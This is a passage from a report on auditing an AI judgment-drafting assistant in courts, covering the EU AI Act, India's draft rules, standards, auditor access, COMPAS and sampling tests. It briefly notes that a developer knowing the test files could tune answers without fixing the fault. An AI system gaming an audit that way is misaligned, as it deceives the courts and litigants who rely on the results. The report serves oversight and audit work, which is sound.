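According to the European Commission, a system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, so having a judge check everything doesn't make the system low-risk. The Act also requires human oversight for high-risk systems. If oversight took a system out of the high-risk class, a provider could escape this duty by complying with it. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory.

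Dividing a system into parts doesn't exempt it either. If the drafting assistant's provider sold a summariser, a law finder and a text generator as separate products and called the summariser preparatory, the Commission would still judge them together because their joint output influences the decision. The Commission gives the example of a system for repetitive cases that extracts and groups facts, searches earlier decisions and suggests text for the judgment. The extraction step could be exempt on its own but not as part of that system.

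The drafting assistant is clearly high-risk. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that drafts small-claims decisions from case data and templates, and the guidelines rule out any exemption because the tool works so close to the decision.

The Commission's position is harder to defend for tools that organise evidence. The Commission accepts that mistakes in a transcript may affect fundamental rights, but leaves transcription outside point 8(a) because the tool isn't meant to analyse anything. It treats chronologies the same way. But a program that builds a chronology has to choose which events to include. If it leaves out the customer's complaint about the untiled wall, it misleads the judge just as a summary without the photograph would. Courts should test such tools even though the Act doesn't class them as high-risk.

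The last row of the table suggests another design for the drafting assistant. The judge could write the decision first, and the software could then compare it with the file and flag the unused photograph. With this design, the provider could claim the exemption, but the court would lose much of the time it now saves on drafting.

Judges can also draft with a general-purpose chatbot. If its provider markets it for every kind of work, the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as intended, even if the terms of service ban them, when the rest of the marketing contradicts the ban. If the provider has clearly excluded such uses, a court that adapts the chatbot for drafting judgments may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The court needs to know this before it starts, because the provider's duties are much heavier than the deployer's.

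An amending regulation has moved the start date of the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The EU Council gave the amendment final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Until December 2027, an auditor can measure the drafting assistant against these duties but can't find the court in breach of them.

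Some older systems have more time to comply. According to the European Commission, a system in use before 2 August 2026 comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission wrote this before the Council approved the amendment, so a court relying on the later deadline should check the cut-off date in the amended Act.

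### The duties that matter for transparency and control

The provider must make sure the system meets the requirements in Articles 12, 13 and 14. Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. The Article doesn't specify what a court's log should contain. An entry showing that the model ran at 10:14 and returned 900 words might help an engineer but would be no use to an appeal court. A decision record also includes the judge's edits and the final decision, which the court may hold in separate software.

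Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the oversight it needs. Article 13 provides this system transparency to the court, but gives the customer in the bathroom claim no right to read the instructions.

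Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The Article directly covers refusing the output and stopping the system, but not replacing the provider, which the court has to arrange for itself. It also requires the provider to enable oversight, which doesn't guarantee that judges exercise it.

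Article 26 sets out most of the court's own duties as deployer. The court must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A party may still be able to appeal after that, so the court should keep decision records at least until the deadlines for appeals and challenges have passed.

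Article 26 also requires the court to tell natural persons when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The customer would learn that the court used the drafting assistant, but the Article doesn't clearly entitle her to know that the assistant summarised her evidence and proposed the award. If the builder trades through a company, this rule doesn't require the court to notify the company.

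Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the system. The court must describe how it will use the assistant, who may be harmed and how, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. A careful assessment would have covered cases where a party's main evidence is a photograph.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It is uncertain how far this right covers court judgments, for two reasons. First, the right applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output, and a court could say that its judges decide on the basis of the file. The EU Court of Justice's reasoning in *SCHUFA* suggests that the right would still apply if judges draw strongly on the drafts. Second, a court could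 argue that a judgment's reasons already give the main elements of the decision, even though those reasons may not reveal the omitted photograph. An auditor who wants a faithful explanation is therefore asking for more than Article 86 clearly guarantees, and should present this requirement as the court's own standard.

Outside enforcement will be limited because Article 74 prevents market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, from interfering with courts acting in their judicial capacity. The authorities can examine the provider's product, but courts will have to arrange much of the checking on how judges use it.

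### India's draft regulations

India's proposed rules ban some uses of AI. The Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) includes the full draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, which were open for comment until 15 July 2026. Once adopted, the regulations will apply in a court only from a date that the Chief Justice of India or the chief justice of the relevant High Court sets, and different provisions can start on different dates. An auditor in India therefore needs to find the notification for the court in question.

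The draft defines explainability as the capacity of an AI system to give a comprehensible account of the "reasoning, factors, weightings, and process" behind an output. A judge, staff member or litigant must be able to understand the account without specialist technical knowledge. The definition covers far more than Article 86, but it has a serious gap. It doesn't expressly require the account to be faithful, so a fluent but false account from a language model could satisfy it.

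Regulation 20 sets absolute prohibitions that no authority may relax. Courts may not base an outcome solely on AI output, or use AI to score a person's risk of missing a hearing, reoffending or lying. India would therefore forbid the missed-hearing score even if it were accurate and the court published its formula. Regulation 20 also forbids any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" system in a court process that may materially affect someone's rights or liberty.

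This last ban is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. Regulation 19 permits legal research and document summaries, subject to approval and human verification, and the definition of a large language model lists both as tasks such models can perform. But the draft defines a "Black Box" as a system, typically using deep learning, whose decision logic nobody can explain in terms of identifiable rules or factors. Language models use deep learning, and nobody can reliably trace a whole summary back to such rules.

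Research and summaries can materially affect people's rights, so the ban can't be assumed to exclude them. In the bathroom claim, for example, a missing photograph can cost the customer €1,800. The ban would stop almost nothing if any clear account from the model counted as an explanation. Read strictly, however, it would forbid language-model summaries in contested cases even though regulation 19 permits them, because the prohibitions override the permission. The drafters could solve this problem by judging a system on what people can test. For example, a court could require each sentence of a summary to link to a page in the file, and require tests of whether the stated factors change the output.

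In India, the drafting assistant would also need separate written approval, because drafting judgments isn't on the list of permitted uses. The draft bars tools from predicting the outcome of disputes, and a system that proposes an award comes close to doing that.

The draft regulations are surprisingly lenient on verification. Officers must take reasonable care to check AI output, but the responsible officer may dispense with the check by recording reasons in writing. A month after publishing this text, the same court held in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* that a decision relying on invented precedents is no decision at all. A judge who skipped the check and recorded good reasons could comply with the regulations and still produce a void judgment. The final version should at least remove this option for legal authorities. (The draft also has rules on audits, registers, contracts, overrides and fallback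 procedures.)

### Guidance for courts and its legal force

England and Wales relies on guidance instead of a dedicated statute. The position statement of October 2026 is for senior judges who work with HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) is for individual judges, tribunal members, clerks and other support staff. Neither document is legislation, so a litigant who thinks a judge ignored either one would still have to appeal on ordinary grounds.

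Some of the safeguards are specific enough to audit as they stand. According to Scottish Legal News, judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. A steering group under the lead judge for AI must assess each new product or use before it can go ahead. An auditor can check all of this from a list of tools, their settings and the steering group's decisions.

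The drafting assistant would probably go beyond what the 2025 guidance recommends, because it selects the law for every claim. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, a law firm's summary, reports that the guidance accepts AI for summarising long texts but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. India's draft would allow AI legal research with approval, and the AI Act would allow it subject to high-risk duties if the tool analyses the facts of the case, so an auditor can't apply one country's list of acceptable uses in another.

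UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) are voluntary too. A court can adopt them as policy, but they don't give litigants enforceable rights. The guidelines treat explainability, auditability and human oversight as separate principles, which is sensible because a system can meet one and fail another.

The Council of Europe's "under user control" principle comes from CEPEJ's 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, which isn't binding either. Under this principle, professionals such as judges should be able to review the decisions and data behind a result at any time, and depart from that result because of the features of the case. Litigants should be told in clear language whether a proposed solution is binding and whether AI has processed their case, and should be able to object so that a court hears them directly. This right to object goes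 further than the Articles of the AI Act described above. A court that announces it follows the charter should be able to show an auditor how the customer in the bathroom claim could have used that right.

### What technical standards add

Technical standards turn broad duties into things that engineers can build and check. ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, is a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. ISO uses this type of document when a subject isn't ready for a full international standard. It covers whether operators can see what state a system is in, move it into another state, and take control without undue burden. Applying these criteria to the drafting assistant shows that "off" is ambiguous, because stopping new drafts leaves the old ones in the judges' queues.

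IEEE 7001, a standard finished in 2021, sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, the public, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. This helps an auditor score a system separately for each group. The drafting assistant might score well for judges, who can click from a sentence to its source, but 0 for the parties. Some levels depend on whether the system can answer questions such as why it acted as it did, and an auditor still has to test whether the answers are true.

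The European standards for the AI Act would have more legal effect. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. An auditor or regulator can still produce evidence that it doesn't. The European Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy, according to its *General FAQ*.

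Most of this work is unfinished. The two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, they had published one harmonised standard by October 2026, on quality management for providers. That standard covers how a company manages its development and checks, but a well-run company can still supply a model that omits photographs.

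The logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was a draft for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes requirements for logging events that help people analyse hazards, spot substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), a related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June. The human-oversight part came later, and the German standards body took comments on it until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The transparency part is also a draft.

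Courts will still have much to decide once the standards are finished. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency part as mainly for organisations that supply AI systems and not specific to any sector. The logging draft has the same scope, so neither can set a limit on omitted documents for a small-claims court. For now, complying with the drafts gives a provider no legal presumption in its favour, and an auditor should ask any provider that advertises compliance which version it used and what it tested.

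### Writing requirements that can fail

Article 14 requires effective oversight, but two auditors could watch the same judges and disagree about whether their oversight was effective. To make the requirement testable, the auditor has to specify who must do what, in which cases, and what result counts as failure. For the drafting assistant, the requirement could be that judges correct errors in the draft before they sign it, and the measure could be the share of planted errors they catch. The court then sets the pass mark before anyone sees a result, because it would otherwise be tempted to choose a mark the judges had already met.

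The pass marks below are invented, and a real court would have to justify its own. Suppose the court requires judges to catch at least 80% of planted errors. In the earlier example, judges noticed half of the 360 omissions a year, and 60 decisions were wrong. If they caught 80%, they would miss 72, and about 24 decisions a year would still be wrong. The court should say openly that it accepts this number, or set a higher mark.

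An average can also hide a judge who checks nothing. If ten judges each receive ten planted errors, and nine judges catch nine each while the tenth catches none, the total is 81 out of 100 and the court passes. The auditor should therefore also look at how results vary between judges.

Decision records pass if the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are incomplete. A sample of 20 is too small to show this, because even if 13% of all records were incomplete, a random sample of that size would contain no incomplete record about 6% of the time. The auditor needs a random sample of 59 records, all complete. If 5% of all records were incomplete, the chance of drawing 59 complete ones would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. A plan that allows one incomplete record needs a sample of 93.

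The pass mark for corrections is simpler but weaker. When a judge corrects a fact, the change should reach every part of the draft that depends on it. If she adds the photograph to the summary and the assistant rewrites the reasons but still awards €1,800, the correction has failed. The court requires at least 95 successes in 100 attempts. A system with a true success rate of 90% would still pass about 6% of the time, so an auditor shouldn't report a pass as proof that the true rate is at least 95%.

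Facts that shouldn't matter, such as a party's name, must have no effect beyond rerun noise, which is the variation between runs of an unchanged file. Suppose two runs of the same file produce different awards in 4% of pairs. If the awards differ in 9 of 200 pairs (4.5%) when the auditor changes the claimant's name, that rate alone doesn't suggest the name has an effect. If they differ in 18 pairs (9%), the name probably matters.

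The auditor should also check the direction of the changes. By chance alone, all nine changes would go against claimants with foreign names in only about one in 500 tests. The requirement has to set the number of pairs in advance, because a test with ten pairs would miss most real effects.

The table applies this method to the main duties. Some requirements are stricter than the AI Act because they also reflect the principles of fair procedure. For example, the parties must learn both that the court used the assistant and what the assistant did.

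| Duty | Requirement for the drafting assistant | Evidence | Test | Pass mark (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records (Articles 12 and 26) | Every claim has a complete decision record | Stored records | Check a random sample for the inputs, model version, output, edits and final decision | 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of records are incomplete |
| Inform the court (Article 13) | The instructions state how often summaries omit an important document | Instructions and the provider's test results | Repeat the measurement on the court's closed files | The court's rate is no higher than the stated rate, allowing for sampling error |
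| Tell the parties (Article 26) | Each party learns before the decision that the court uses the assistant, and for what | Notices in the case files | Check the notices in a random sample of claims | Every party in the sample received a notice |
| Explain the output (Article 86) and treat parties impartially | Explanations name the facts that changed the draft, and irrelevant facts don't change it | Explanations and pairs of drafts | Paired-file test | The named facts change the draft; irrelevant facts have no effect beyond rerun noise |
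| Allow correction (Article 14) | A judge's correction reaches every part of the draft that depends on it | Drafts before and after correction | Make 100 corrections in test files | At least 95 of the 100 succeed |
| Allow stopping (Article 14) | An authorised person can stop the assistant for all judges, and work continues | System logs and the fallback procedure | Stop the assistant in a rehearsal | No new drafts appear, and every waiting claim reaches a judge |
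| Oversee effectively (Articles 14 and 26) | Judges correct errors before they sign | Test drafts and the judges' edits | Seeded-error test | Judges catch at least 80% of planted errors |
| Assess the effect on rights (Article 27) | The court identifies who may suffer harm, how, and what it will do about it | The dated assessment | Compare the assessment with the list in Article 27 | The assessment covers every item and predates the first live claim |

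## Choosing an auditor, getting access and checking the records

The court and the provider hold most of the evidence these tests need, so the value of an audit depends on who does it and what they can see. The court, a regulator or a firm hired by the court can audit the drafting assistant. Outside researchers can also audit it using whatever evidence they can obtain.

| Auditor | Independence | Skill | Access |
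|---|---|---|---|
| The court's own staff | Weak, because they report to the people who chose the system | Good on procedure, often thin on AI | Case files and records, plus whatever the provider's contract allows |
| A regulator | Strong | Varies, and few specialise in courts | Legal powers over the provider, but little reach into judges' work |
| A hired firm | Depends on who selects and pays it | Often good on software, but may need a lawyer's help | Whatever the contract allows |
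| Outside researchers | Usually strong | Often good on statistics | Public records and published judgments |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. The paper is about companies that develop the most capable AI models, but its argument also applies to courts. A court employee who discovers that the drafting assistant omits photographs has to report the problem to the managers who bought the assistant.

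Hiring a firm only partly solves this. Brundage and colleagues say that the fee must not depend on the result, but that a firm may still go easy on a client it wants to work for again next year. They recommend finding ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the body they audit. They also note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

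A court has a further difficulty in hiring an auditor because the audit covers its own judges as well as the provider's software. It is fairly sound for the court to pay a firm to examine the software, since a buyer wants to know about faults. But the firm also has to test whether the judges catch errors, so the court would be paying for an audit of itself. A judicial council or national audit office should therefore choose and pay the firm if either can. The justice ministry is a worse choice because the government is often a party to court cases.

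The auditor should talk to people as well as test software. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a process that includes interviewing everyone involved in a system and charting who is responsible at each stage. The researchers tried it on a public agency's housing allocation tool and a private firm's document tagger, and interviewed six experts. The evidence is early, but interviews can uncover problems that don't appear in logs, such as two managers who each think the other has the authority to switch the assistant off.

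### How judicial independence limits outside supervision

Article 55(3) of the GDPR bars data protection authorities from supervising courts "acting in their judicial capacity". The EU Court of Justice read this phrase broadly in *X and Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022). It held that a court was acting judicially when it let journalists see case documents so they could report on a hearing, because outside supervision of such work could indirectly influence judges. Drafting judgments is much closer to the core of a judge's work, so a data protection authority almost certainly can't inspect how judges use the drafting assistant.

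Article 74(8) of the AI Act places a similar limit on market surveillance authorities. For court systems, each EU country must assign market surveillance to its data protection authority or to a body that meets similar conditions.

Neither article releases courts from the underlying duties. The GDPR's recitals suggest that countries should assign supervision of this work to bodies within the judicial system. The EU Court of Justice set up its own internal body of this kind in 2019. A national court could do the same and let that body appoint outside experts.

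An independent auditor also protects judges from their own superiors. A court president who knows which judges reject the most drafts could hold it against them when assigning cases. The auditor can reduce this risk by giving each judge their own results and the president only the totals and the range. Tests should use closed or invented files, so that nobody puts pressure on a judge over a live case.

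### India's in-house rule and the case for outsiders

India's draft regulations are the most restrictive. In regulation 38, the Supreme Court of India proposes that courts audit every AI system "in-house" at least once a year. Courts could not share source code, algorithms, datasets or other details of a system's design with a third party for an audit outside court premises.

Caution is reasonable because case files contain medical records and family disputes, and a leaked copy of the drafting assistant's instructions could help a litigant write a claim that exploits them. But the judges' committee that approves a system also directs the audits, and the officials it oversees monitor the system and maintain the incident records. If the assistant turns out to be bad, the committee has to admit that it was wrong to approve it. The rule is also hard to reconcile with regulation 12 of the same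 draft, which requires "independent oversight" where the risk to people's rights is higher.

National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) proposes that the courts keep a list of audit firms that have passed security checks, much as India's public auditor does. Access to source code would stay restricted, but these firms could test how a system behaves.

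This is a better rule than the draft's because most of the tests in the previous section need only test files and the drafts the assistant produces from them. But it restricts access to design information too much. An auditor who can't see the assistant's instructions may discover that it omits photographs but not why. The draft's ban concerns audits outside court premises, so if the final version dropped the words "in-house", a vetted expert could read the code and instructions in a locked room at the court and leave with only their notes.

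### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. The table applies the main ones to the drafting assistant.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Drafts from files the auditor chooses | How often summaries omit a document in the test files | The cause, and how the assistant handles kinds of file nobody tested |
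| Internal scores (one form of "grey-box") | The probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens | Whether a confident draft was nearly a toss-up | Whether the likelier result was right |
| Weights ("white-box") | The whole model, to run, inspect and retrain | Rare inputs that cause failures, and some of what the model represents internally | What the provider knew and why it made its choices |
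| Training and design documents ("outside-the-box") | Data sources, code, instructions and the provider's own test results | Where a fault came from, and whether the provider knew about it | Whether the system behaves as the documents describe |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because the answers show how it behaves. The answers show this only if the auditor queries the version that judges use, with the same settings. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor should therefore keep the test files secret from the provider.

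Internal scores can reveal doubt that the text hides. Suppose a draft says that the builder's claim "succeeds", and the model gave that word a probability of 51% and "fails" 47%. The judge sees a firm conclusion, though another run could easily have produced the opposite one. (These probabilities describe the model's choice of words, so they don't mean that the claim has a 51% chance of being right in law.)

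With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model most towards an error, which is far more efficient than guessing. The auditor can also examine the model's internal state. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. If a classifier can't predict from the chatbot's internal state whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than sample conversations could provide. An auditor could use the same method to test whether a model's internal state reveals a claimant's nationality. But these methods are imperfect, and nobody can yet fully explain how a large model reaches its output.

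Full access to a model's weights doesn't replace the other kinds of access. An auditor can't tell from the weights whether the provider's own tests had revealed the missing photographs. In most audits, I expect the documents to be more useful to a court than the weights, because many likely faults lie outside the model, such as a document reader that skips images, a badly worded instruction or an out-of-date legal database. The provider may also have built the assistant on another company's model and have no weights to share.

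Providers will object that deeper access puts their trade secrets at risk. Casper and colleagues propose three protections: software that lets an auditor test a model without copying it, a secure room on the developer's premises, and confidentiality agreements like those that bind financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues add that the provider shouldn't be able to watch the tests. They also want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, if a provider refuses access without a good reason.

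The audit report should state what access the auditor had, because "no bias found" means much less after 200 queries than after a month with the code and training data.

### What outsiders learned about COMPAS

Outsiders can check a system's scores against outcomes even if they cannot query the system, as the news organisation ProPublica did with COMPAS, the secret risk score in *Loomis*. In 2016 ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters matched defendants' scores with court and jail records and checked who was arrested again within two years.

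An auditor can calculate COMPAS's error rates by race without access to its formula. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

Their meaning is disputed. *Response to ProPublica*, by the vendor, equivant, rejects the conclusion of racial bias, and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also attacks the analysis. ProPublica's own data partly support the vendor. Among people rated medium or high risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the rating meant roughly the same for both groups. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, and disclosing the formula would not have settled which one a court should adopt.

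The formula would have helped answer a separate question about what caused the scores. ProPublica calculated that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argued in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that ProPublica was wrong about how the score treats age. In their analysis, COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

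Rudin and colleagues partly reconstructed the violence score. The vendor's guide described it as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three questionnaire subtotals, but did not give the weights. If that description was accurate, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line. The researchers plotted the scores and found that the lowest ones formed a curve, so the guide appeared to be wrong.

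They acknowledged that they could not verify their hypotheses, because they had none of the 12 answers about work and education and none of the 10 about substance abuse. They also found people with long criminal records and low scores, but couldn't tell whether the cause was a typing error, a calculation error or the formula working as intended.

Outsiders even struggled to establish how many inputs the COMPAS score had. Researchers had put the number at 137. The vendor, equivant, said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment used six and that most of the rest measured defendants' needs. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) later gave a figure of up to 26 questionnaire items for the violence score. Some of this disagreement may come from some sources counting questions and others counting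 subtotals, but a published formula would have prevented it.

The same article quotes the vendor as saying that every agency using COMPAS already had full access to its variables and logic. If so, the agencies could have done the checks that outsiders couldn't, and a court that has such access should use it. Publishing data and code also helps others find mistakes in an analysis. Rudin and colleagues say they found the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had released both.

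Outsiders would find the drafting assistant harder to audit than a risk score. Anyone with the arrest records can check a risk score's prediction two years later. No later event shows whether the customer should have paid €1,800, so someone has to reread the case file. Researchers who see only the signed judgments can't do that or tell which words came from the assistant.

### What the contract must contain

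The court has most bargaining power before it signs, so it should settle access then. For the drafting assistant, the contract should contain at least these terms:

- The court and any auditor it appoints may test the complete system, in the version judges use, without the provider watching.
- The provider supplies its instructions to the model, a description of the training data, a list of known faults and all its relevant test results, including the bad ones.
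- The model version stays fixed until the court agrees to a change, and the provider keeps old versions available until the deadlines for appeals have passed.
- The provider gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its instructions, the document reader or the legal database. It may install urgent security fixes at once but must report them the same day.
- The provider reports serious faults promptly, including those that other customers find.
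- The court owns the decision records and can still read them after the contract ends.
- Subcontractors accept the same duties, including any company that supplies the underlying model.

(The 30 days are an invented figure.) Regulation 46 of India's draft already requires several of these terms. Contracts must cover cooperation with audits, a right to inspect the system and its data, incident reporting, and complete technical documentation of the model's design and training data. They must also ban retraining on court data without written approval. But the regulation doesn't list fixed versions or advance notice of changes.

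That omission could make the yearly audit nearly useless. National Law University, Jodhpur points out that providers may update cloud-hosted models weekly, so a court could be using a system very different from the one it approved. The university wants any material update to cancel the approval and trigger a fast reassessment. But the fast procedure it names is open only to administrative tools that don't affect judges' decisions, so the drafting assistant would need a different one. The court could keep 200 closed files as a standing test and run each new version on them before judges use it.

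Brundage and colleagues likewise say that each audit finding should state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and settings, and should lapse when one of them changes materially. They suggest checking things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, reviewing major changes as they happen, and monitoring the system's behaviour continuously.

### Checking the register, the notices and the records

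The auditor can start with the public register, if the court has one. India's draft requires each court to list its approved systems, with their purposes, suppliers, approval dates, impact assessments, audits and incidents. Courts may withhold parts of the register from the public for confidentiality or security. The auditor should compare the entry for the drafting assistant with what is running on judges' computers. They should also compare the whole register with the court's software invoices, and ask the court to explain any paid chatbot subscription that isn't in the register.

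Incident records need a similar comparison. The Indian definition of an incident includes an error that creates a substantial risk of harm, even if somebody catches it in time. In the invented court, judges notice about 180 omitted documents a year. If the incident database has no entries for a year, judges are probably correcting the drafts without reporting the errors, so the provider never learns about the fault.

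India's draft requires courts to inform parties in a timely and accessible way when AI materially assists with work that may affect their proceedings. For each claim in the sample, the auditor next checks that both parties received a notice, before the decision, that the assistant summarises evidence and proposes a result.

The Indian draft does not require a decision record for each case. It requires courts to declare their own use of AI on a standard form, but the university had to ask for the final version to include that form. An appeal court couldn't use a register of systems to find out what happened in the bathroom claim, so a court in India should make its own rule requiring a decision record for each case.

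A complete record for the drafting assistant contains:

- the documents in the case file, and the exact text and images that the software sent to the model
- the model version, its settings and instructions, and any legal texts it retrieved
- the summary and draft as the model produced them, before anyone edited them
- the judge's changes, and the signed decision

The record should also be hard to alter. A common method is to calculate a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and store that code with a body outside the court.

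Recording every keystroke would go too far. The auditor would learn little more from it than from comparing the draft with the signed decision, and it could expose a judge's passing thoughts. India's draft also bans the use of AI to monitor judicial officers continuously. Where deliberations are secret, an outside auditor can confirm that the edits exist without reading them, and someone the judiciary appoints can review their content. Mediation needs even stricter limits because of its confidentiality rules.

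The auditor then checks that every authority cited in the sampled decisions exists, that the reference leads to it, that any quoted passage appears in it, that it supports the point for which the judge cites it, and that it was still good law on the day of the decision. Software can do most of the first three checks, but a lawyer should do the other two. Two of the six precedents in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* were real cases with invented paragraphs, which a check for existence alone would have missed.

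Citations are easier to check in small claims because the cases repeatedly rely on the same law. If 300 decisions contain 1,100 citations to 140 authorities, the auditor needs to confirm that those 140 authorities exist, but still has to check whether the authority supports the point in all 1,100 citations.

### Rebuilding one decision

Before relying on the records in bulk, the auditor should reconstruct one decision from its record, from start to finish. In the bathroom claim, the auditor can trace the photograph. The case file lists it as an attachment, so the auditor checks whether the software sent it to the model. If it didn't, the document reader lost the photograph, and a better model would not help. If it did but the photograph is missing from the summary, the model left it out. The auditor then compares the draft with the signed decision to see whether the judge put it back.

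If an auditor reruns the same file as a final check, the new draft will often differ from the original, even if nobody has tampered with anything. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs can produce different words, and each choice affects everything after it.

Setting the model to always choose the most likely token reduces the variation but may not remove it. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A busy server may group its calculations differently from one run to the next, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses.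 The provider may also have changed the model, its instructions or the legal database since the original run.

The stored draft is therefore the evidence of what the judge saw, and a rerun can't replace it. Reruns can still help the auditor measure how often a fault occurs. If the auditor runs the bathroom file 20 times on the original version and the summary omits the photograph 17 times, the assistant has a consistent problem with that file. If the summary omits it once, the customer was probably unlucky, though a fault that occurs in one run in 20 would still matter across 12,000 claims.

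### How many records to check

The auditor should draw the sample at random from the court's list of signed decisions. A sample drawn from the stored records would miss the worst failure, which is a claim with no record. The auditor should draw the sample personally, after the period under review has ended, so that nobody can tidy the chosen files.

If the auditor checks 300 files and finds no failures, the same calculation that gave the sample of 59 lets the auditor be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%, because 0.99^300 is about 4.9%. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of files, which gives 3/300, or 1%. A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 120 failures a year among 12,000 claims.

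In the worked example, 6 of the 300 records are incomplete (an invented result). Four lack the model version, and two lack the original draft because the judge's edits overwrote it. The best estimate of the rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. If the true rate were at the lower end, a sample of 300 would contain six or more incomplete records only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, the sample would contain six or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For the whole year, the interval corresponds to roughly 80 to 520 incomplete records.

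Statisticians call this an exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. The simpler formula in many textbooks gives 2% plus or minus 1.6 points, which is a little too optimistic here. That formula is unusable when there are no failures, because it then gives 0% plus or minus 0 points.

The drafting assistant passes this requirement. The court wanted 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of records are incomplete, which allows up to eight incomplete records in a sample of 300 files. A sample of 59 files takes less work to check but allows none, so a court with 2% of its records incomplete would fail about 70% of the time. With 300 files, it would fail about 15% of the time.

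The auditor should still examine the six failures after a pass, checking how serious each one is and whether they form a pattern. The two missing drafts are more serious than the four missing version numbers, because without a draft nobody can tell what the judge changed. If all four records without a version number date from the week after an update, one repair may fix them. If all six failures came from one judge who signed 30 of the sampled decisions, that judge's failure rate is 20%, which can't be seen from the court-wide rate of 2%.

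## Testing whether the system's explanations are true

A complete decision record preserves the reasons given in a draft, but the auditor still has to check whether those reasons led to the result. In the bathroom claim, the draft might base the full award on three points: the builder did the work, the customer accepted it, and nothing supports her complaint. If all three were right, they would justify €1,800. To check whether that figure instead resulted from leaving the photograph out of the summary, an auditor can add the photograph and run the drafting step again several times. If the award now usually comes out at €1,500, the omission caused the higher award.

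The draft's three points are a justification, whereas a faithful explanation would name the missing photograph. The auditor can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing facts in the case. The output should change if the explanation names the changed fact and stay the same if it doesn't. A draft can fail both tests and still contain good legal reasons.

| Legal purpose | What the person needs | Why |
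|---|---|---|
| Appealing against a judgment | The judge's justification | The appeal court asks whether the law and evidence support the result |
| Checking a draft before signing | A justification that links each fact to the file | The judge must decide whether the result is right, whatever produced it |
| Challenging an automated score | A faithful explanation | Nobody can correct an entry without knowing that it mattered |
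| Complaining of discrimination | Tests of outcomes across many cases | A biased decision can come with lawful reasons |
| Repairing the system | A faithful explanation | The provider has to know which step lost the photograph |

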